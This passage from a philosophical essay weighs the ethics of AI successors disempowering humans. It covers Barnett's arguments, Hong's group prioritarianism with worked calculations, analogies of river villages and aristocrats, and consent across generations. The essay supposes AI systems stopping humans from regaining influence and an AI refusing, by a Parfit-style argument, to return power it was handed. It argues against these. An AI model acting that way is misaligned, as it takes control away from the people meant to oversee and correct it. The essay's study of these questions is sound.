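In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" is vague. It could describe a future in which humans receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live very well. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would be ten times the world's current output.

In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy and says he does not want AI to replace anyone by force. He denies only that extinction would destroy all future value, since an AI civilization could carry on. A reader objected that part of his case seemed to excuse genocide whenever the replacements were better at producing utility, but his stated position rules this out. He wants equal consideration for AI systems, which supports the outcome reading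 but gives no reason to discount human interests.

The comparison with the aristocracy works for income but fails in other ways. The aristocrats' descendants joined the society that displaced their class, and they shared in its gains. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an heiress to an American railway fortune. A duke's great-granddaughter today can become a surgeon or stand for Parliament, and her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Humans in the scenario cannot marry into the AI lineage, and their children will be human too. The comparison would be much closer if humans could join that lineage through some merging of human and artificial minds that they were free to accept or refuse.

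Aristocrats also lost power over other people. A landlord who could once choose the local member of Parliament had no right to that power, so losing it was not an injustice. Humans might likewise have no right to some of their power. If AI systems have lives of their own, owning them could be as hard to defend as owning people, and humans could not reasonably demand compensation for having to stop. But humans in the scenario also lose almost all their say over human schools, hospitals and towns, whereas aristocrats kept an equal say in such things.

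Ian Turner, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could live off their property, as retired people do, under laws that protected it. He pointed out that everyone is weak compared with the rest of society, but most people don't fear it because the law protects them. Turner doubted that such laws would bind AI systems far more capable than the lawmakers, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used the law to keep humans out of their habitat. He also expected AI systems to invest better than humans and eventually own everything.

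Ordinary citizens are safer than Barnett's comparison suggests, because everyone else is also weak alone and we all want the law that protects us from theft. AI systems might have laws that protect them well but do nothing for humans.

The history of the aristocracy also gives reason to doubt that property will protect humans. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling the political system, and still lost their relative power, violently in many countries. Barnett can reply that he doesn't hope to preserve relative power. But people who can't keep it have to rely on others to protect their comfort.

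Barnett suggests that much of the resistance to his view comes from loyalty to the human species. Handfield agrees in *A good exit* that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial, since they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Partial reasons can still be important. Adams describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, the arts, a more just society and hopes for one's grandchildren. He thinks even visitors from another planet would owe this project some respect. An impartial judge can recognize a mother's special claim to raise her own child, and could likewise recognize a human claim to continue human projects.

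### Beneficent replacement and group prioritarianism

Other impartial arguments go further than Barnett's and support replacing humans altogether. Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) sets out the problem using "supers", AI systems that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. Suppose the resources needed for one happy human could support ten supers, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing. Beneficent Replacement is the principle that swapping the human for the ten supers always makes the world better.

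In a population of 100 humans with one unit of wellbeing each, replacing one human with ten supers at 100 units each raises total wellbeing from 100 to 1,099 and the average from 1 to about 10. After 100 such swaps, there are 1,000 supers and no humans, and each swap has raised both the total and the average.

Prioritarians give priority to the worse off by applying a function such as the square root to each individual's wellbeing before adding it up, but this still counts every swap as an improvement. A human then contributes 1 and ten supers contribute 10 each, so each swap adds 99. Holding that an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both would avoid this result, but it would make very many futures impossible to compare.

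Hong instead applies the function to the total wellbeing of each group:

overall good = *g*(wellbeing of supers) + *g*(wellbeing of humans)

The function *g* always rises, but less and less steeply, so a group that already has a great deal of wellbeing adds less to the overall good with each further unit. Let humans receive *x* percent of all resources and supers *y* percent, and let supers be 1,000 times as efficient. With the square root for *g*, the task is to maximize

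√(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100

At the best division, moving a tiny amount of resources either way makes no difference, so the marginal values are equal:

√1000 / (2√*y*) = 1 / (2√*x*)

This gives *y* = 1000*x*, so *x* = 100/1001, or about 0.1 percent.

With a natural logarithm for *g*, the overall good becomes

ln(1000*y*) + ln *x* = ln 1000 + ln *y* + ln *x*

The supers' efficiency is now a constant that doesn't depend on how resources are divided. The marginal values are 1/*y* and 1/*x*, which are equal when each group gets 50 percent.

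| Function | Efficiency of supers | Best share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 1,000 times | 0% |
| Square root | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Square root | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| Logarithm | Any | 50% |

The square root gives humans very little protection. In the example with 100 humans, their best share, 0.1 percent of the resources, would support only a tenth of a person, and replacing the last human would still raise the overall good from 315.6 to 316.2. With resources for eight billion people, the same share would support about eight million. But if the resources are the four billion galaxies that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats as reachable, humans would get about four million galaxies. The logarithm is far more protective, perhaps too much so. It falls without limit as a group's wellbeing approaches zero, so no gain to the supers could make up for leaving humans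 with nothing.

Under either function, the formula doesn't support the moral-weight reading, because it adds a separate term for each group. With the square root, as with the sum of square roots for two branches, raising humans' total wellbeing from 30 to 60 adds about 2.27 whether the supers' total is 0, 100 or 100,000. The supers' efficiency does weaken the case for spending on humans, because the same resources would produce more wellbeing elsewhere. But the better off the supers already are, the stronger the human claim to the remaining resources, because giving more to the supers then adds less to the overall good. An extra 1 percent of resources for the supers adds 4.9 if they start with 10 percent, but only 1.7 if they start with 90 percent.

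The result depends on treating humans and supers as two groups. If they were one group, the formula would reduce to the plain total, and humans would get nothing. A definition of humanity wide enough to include AI successors could therefore remove the protection Hong wants to give humans. Hong suggests that groups are morally relevant when membership helps explain large differences in wellbeing. By that test, humans and supers would be separate groups even if they shared all of human culture. If the lineages were less connected, the distinction would be more obvious, but the calculation would not change.

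Dividing people into groups can also produce absurd results. Splitting one group with 1,000 units of wellbeing into two groups with 500 each raises the total contribution from 31.6 to 44.7. A government could then seem to improve the world by mistreating bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To avoid this, Hong holds that we cannot compare outcomes that contain different groups. On this view, if case B contains no conscious AI systems, case C is not better than B. That would undermine even the outcome reading, which seemed almost trivially true. This is a serious drawback, because it means that adding billions of wonderful lives would not be an improvement even if it made no one worse off. Once both groups exist, however, we can compare outcomes in which humans survive with outcomes in which they die out, because these contain the same groups.

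Hong also counts a group's past wellbeing, partly to explain why people may owe reparations to a group that is no longer worse off. But the happier humanity was before the division, the less priority this could give humans afterwards, even though those born later never enjoyed that happiness. Because the formula protects a group's total wellbeing rather than any particular person's, it would allow some humans to suffer so that others could gain more. It also assigns value to self-government only for its effects on wellbeing.

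### Three histories

All of these calculations compare outcomes but leave out how those outcomes came about. Suppose two villages lie on a river, and the upper one prospers while the lower one becomes poor. This could happen in at least three ways. A blight could ruin the lower village's crops while the upper village did well from its own orchards. A landslide could divert the river into the upper village's fields, or the upper village could dig a channel and take the water.

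In the history with the blight, the upper village's success does nothing to justify the lower village's poverty, because neither depends on the other. Likewise, if AI successors would have flourished anyway, human disempowerment adds nothing to their flourishing, and restoring human power would take little or nothing away from it.

The landslide creates a conflict because the upper village prospers on water that the lower village has lost. AI successors might also flourish because humans lost power, if human control had kept them in servitude or denied them resources they needed. Their gains could then justify some human losses. Ending human ownership of AI systems with lives of their own, for example, would need little further justification. But gains can justify only the losses that were necessary to produce them. Freeing AI systems would not require humans to lose control of human schools,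 just as the upper village doesn't need all the river's water. And those who gain a great deal by luck may still owe something to those who lost.

If the upper village dug the channel, the villagers took what was not theirs, and they should return the water or pay for it. The crops could be the same as after the landslide, so on a theory that counts only wellbeing, the two outcomes would be equally good. Adams gives a reason to resist such theories. He argues that we judge possible changes more clearly than states of affairs considered apart from any history. In his example, a rich population might discover a poorer one and make sacrifices to help it, or one of the two populations might die out. He doubts that we can say precisely how good the resulting world is without knowing which of these happened.

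The gradual loss of influence described by Kulveit and colleagues would combine these histories. Human companies and governments would do much of the early damage. AI systems built later would inherit the benefits without having taken anything, like the upper village after the landslide. If they then used their power to stop humans from regaining influence, they would be taking something themselves, as the upper village would by digging a channel.

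### What people could agree to beforehand

It would also matter whether humans had agreed to give up their power. People alive before the division could give up their own say in government if they understood what they were doing and had a reasonable alternative, but they could not give up anyone else's. If 60 percent of voters chose to hand over power, losing the vote would not mean that the other 40 percent had consented. A gradual transition would also involve little consent. Millions of patients might each choose an AI doctor for good reasons without agreeing that people should have no say in medicine.

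Even those who agreed might change their minds. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that only the young man she married could release her from her promise, and that this young man no longer exists.

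An AI system could use the same argument to refuse older people who wanted back the power they had handed over in their youth. Adams answers this well by reversing Parfit's story. Suppose a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give land away, and both later become liberals. Hardly anyone thinks she should still keep the promise, although his earlier self has disappeared just as completely. Adams concludes that we side with the wife in Parfit's version largely because we share the young man's ideals. An AI system's refusal to return power would also be harder to justify than the wife's refusal, because the system would benefit from it.

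Humans born after the division will not have agreed to a permanent transfer of power to AIs. Parents can affect what their children inherit, and a couple who sell the family farm don't wrong their children if they bring them up properly. But parents cannot sell their children's freedom or sign away their right to vote as adults. A permanent transfer of power is much closer to signing away those rights than to selling a farm.

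Parfit's non-identity problem seems to threaten this conclusion. Who is born depends on exactly when people conceive, so a change as large as the transfer of power would soon affect who exists. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. If someone's life is worth living and they would not have existed without the transfer, it is hard for them to say that it made them worse off.

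However, he has a better complaint about how the AI systems treat him now. They could give him a say today, and refusing leaves him worse off than he could be, whatever led to his birth. A child born because her parents met in a prison camp may owe her existence to the camp, but the guards would still wrong her by keeping her there.

People alive before the division could therefore use their agreement to protect later generations instead of committing them. Parfit notes that once a man has died, he cannot release someone from a promise they made him to help his children. Similarly, before handing over power, people could require the AI systems to promise that any later generation could take it back. Later AI systems might deny that the promise bound them, so it would be safer to make it through lasting institutions, just as states honour debts that earlier governments took on. If later generations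 really could reclaim power, nobody would need to consent on their behalf, and the transfer would not strictly be permanent disempowerment.
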